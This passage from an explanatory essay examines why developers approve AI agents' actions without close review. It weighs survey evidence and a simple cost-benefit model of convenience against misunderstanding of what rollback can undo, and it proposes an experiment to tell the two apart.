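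Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. If false confidence were the main reason for careless approvals, the better-informed developers would probably be more careful. Still, they could have been aware of the risks and wrong about undo, since hearing about a leaked password doesn't teach anyone what a rollback restores.

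In the model, convenience is part of b. If handing over the job without interruptions were worth $70 instead of $20, delegating would be worthwhile even with r at 0.4, since the expected loss is $60. A user who grants an agent very wide permissions may therefore fully understand the rewind button and have decided the risk is worth it.

An experiment could test whether people skip approvals for convenience or because they misunderstand what undo can reverse. Researchers could let participants choose which of an agent's actions need approval, tell half of them exactly what a rollback doesn't reverse, and deduct some of their payment for mistakes. The informed half should ask to approve more of the emails, payments and database changes if misunderstanding drives the choices, while both halves should choose similar settings if convenience does.
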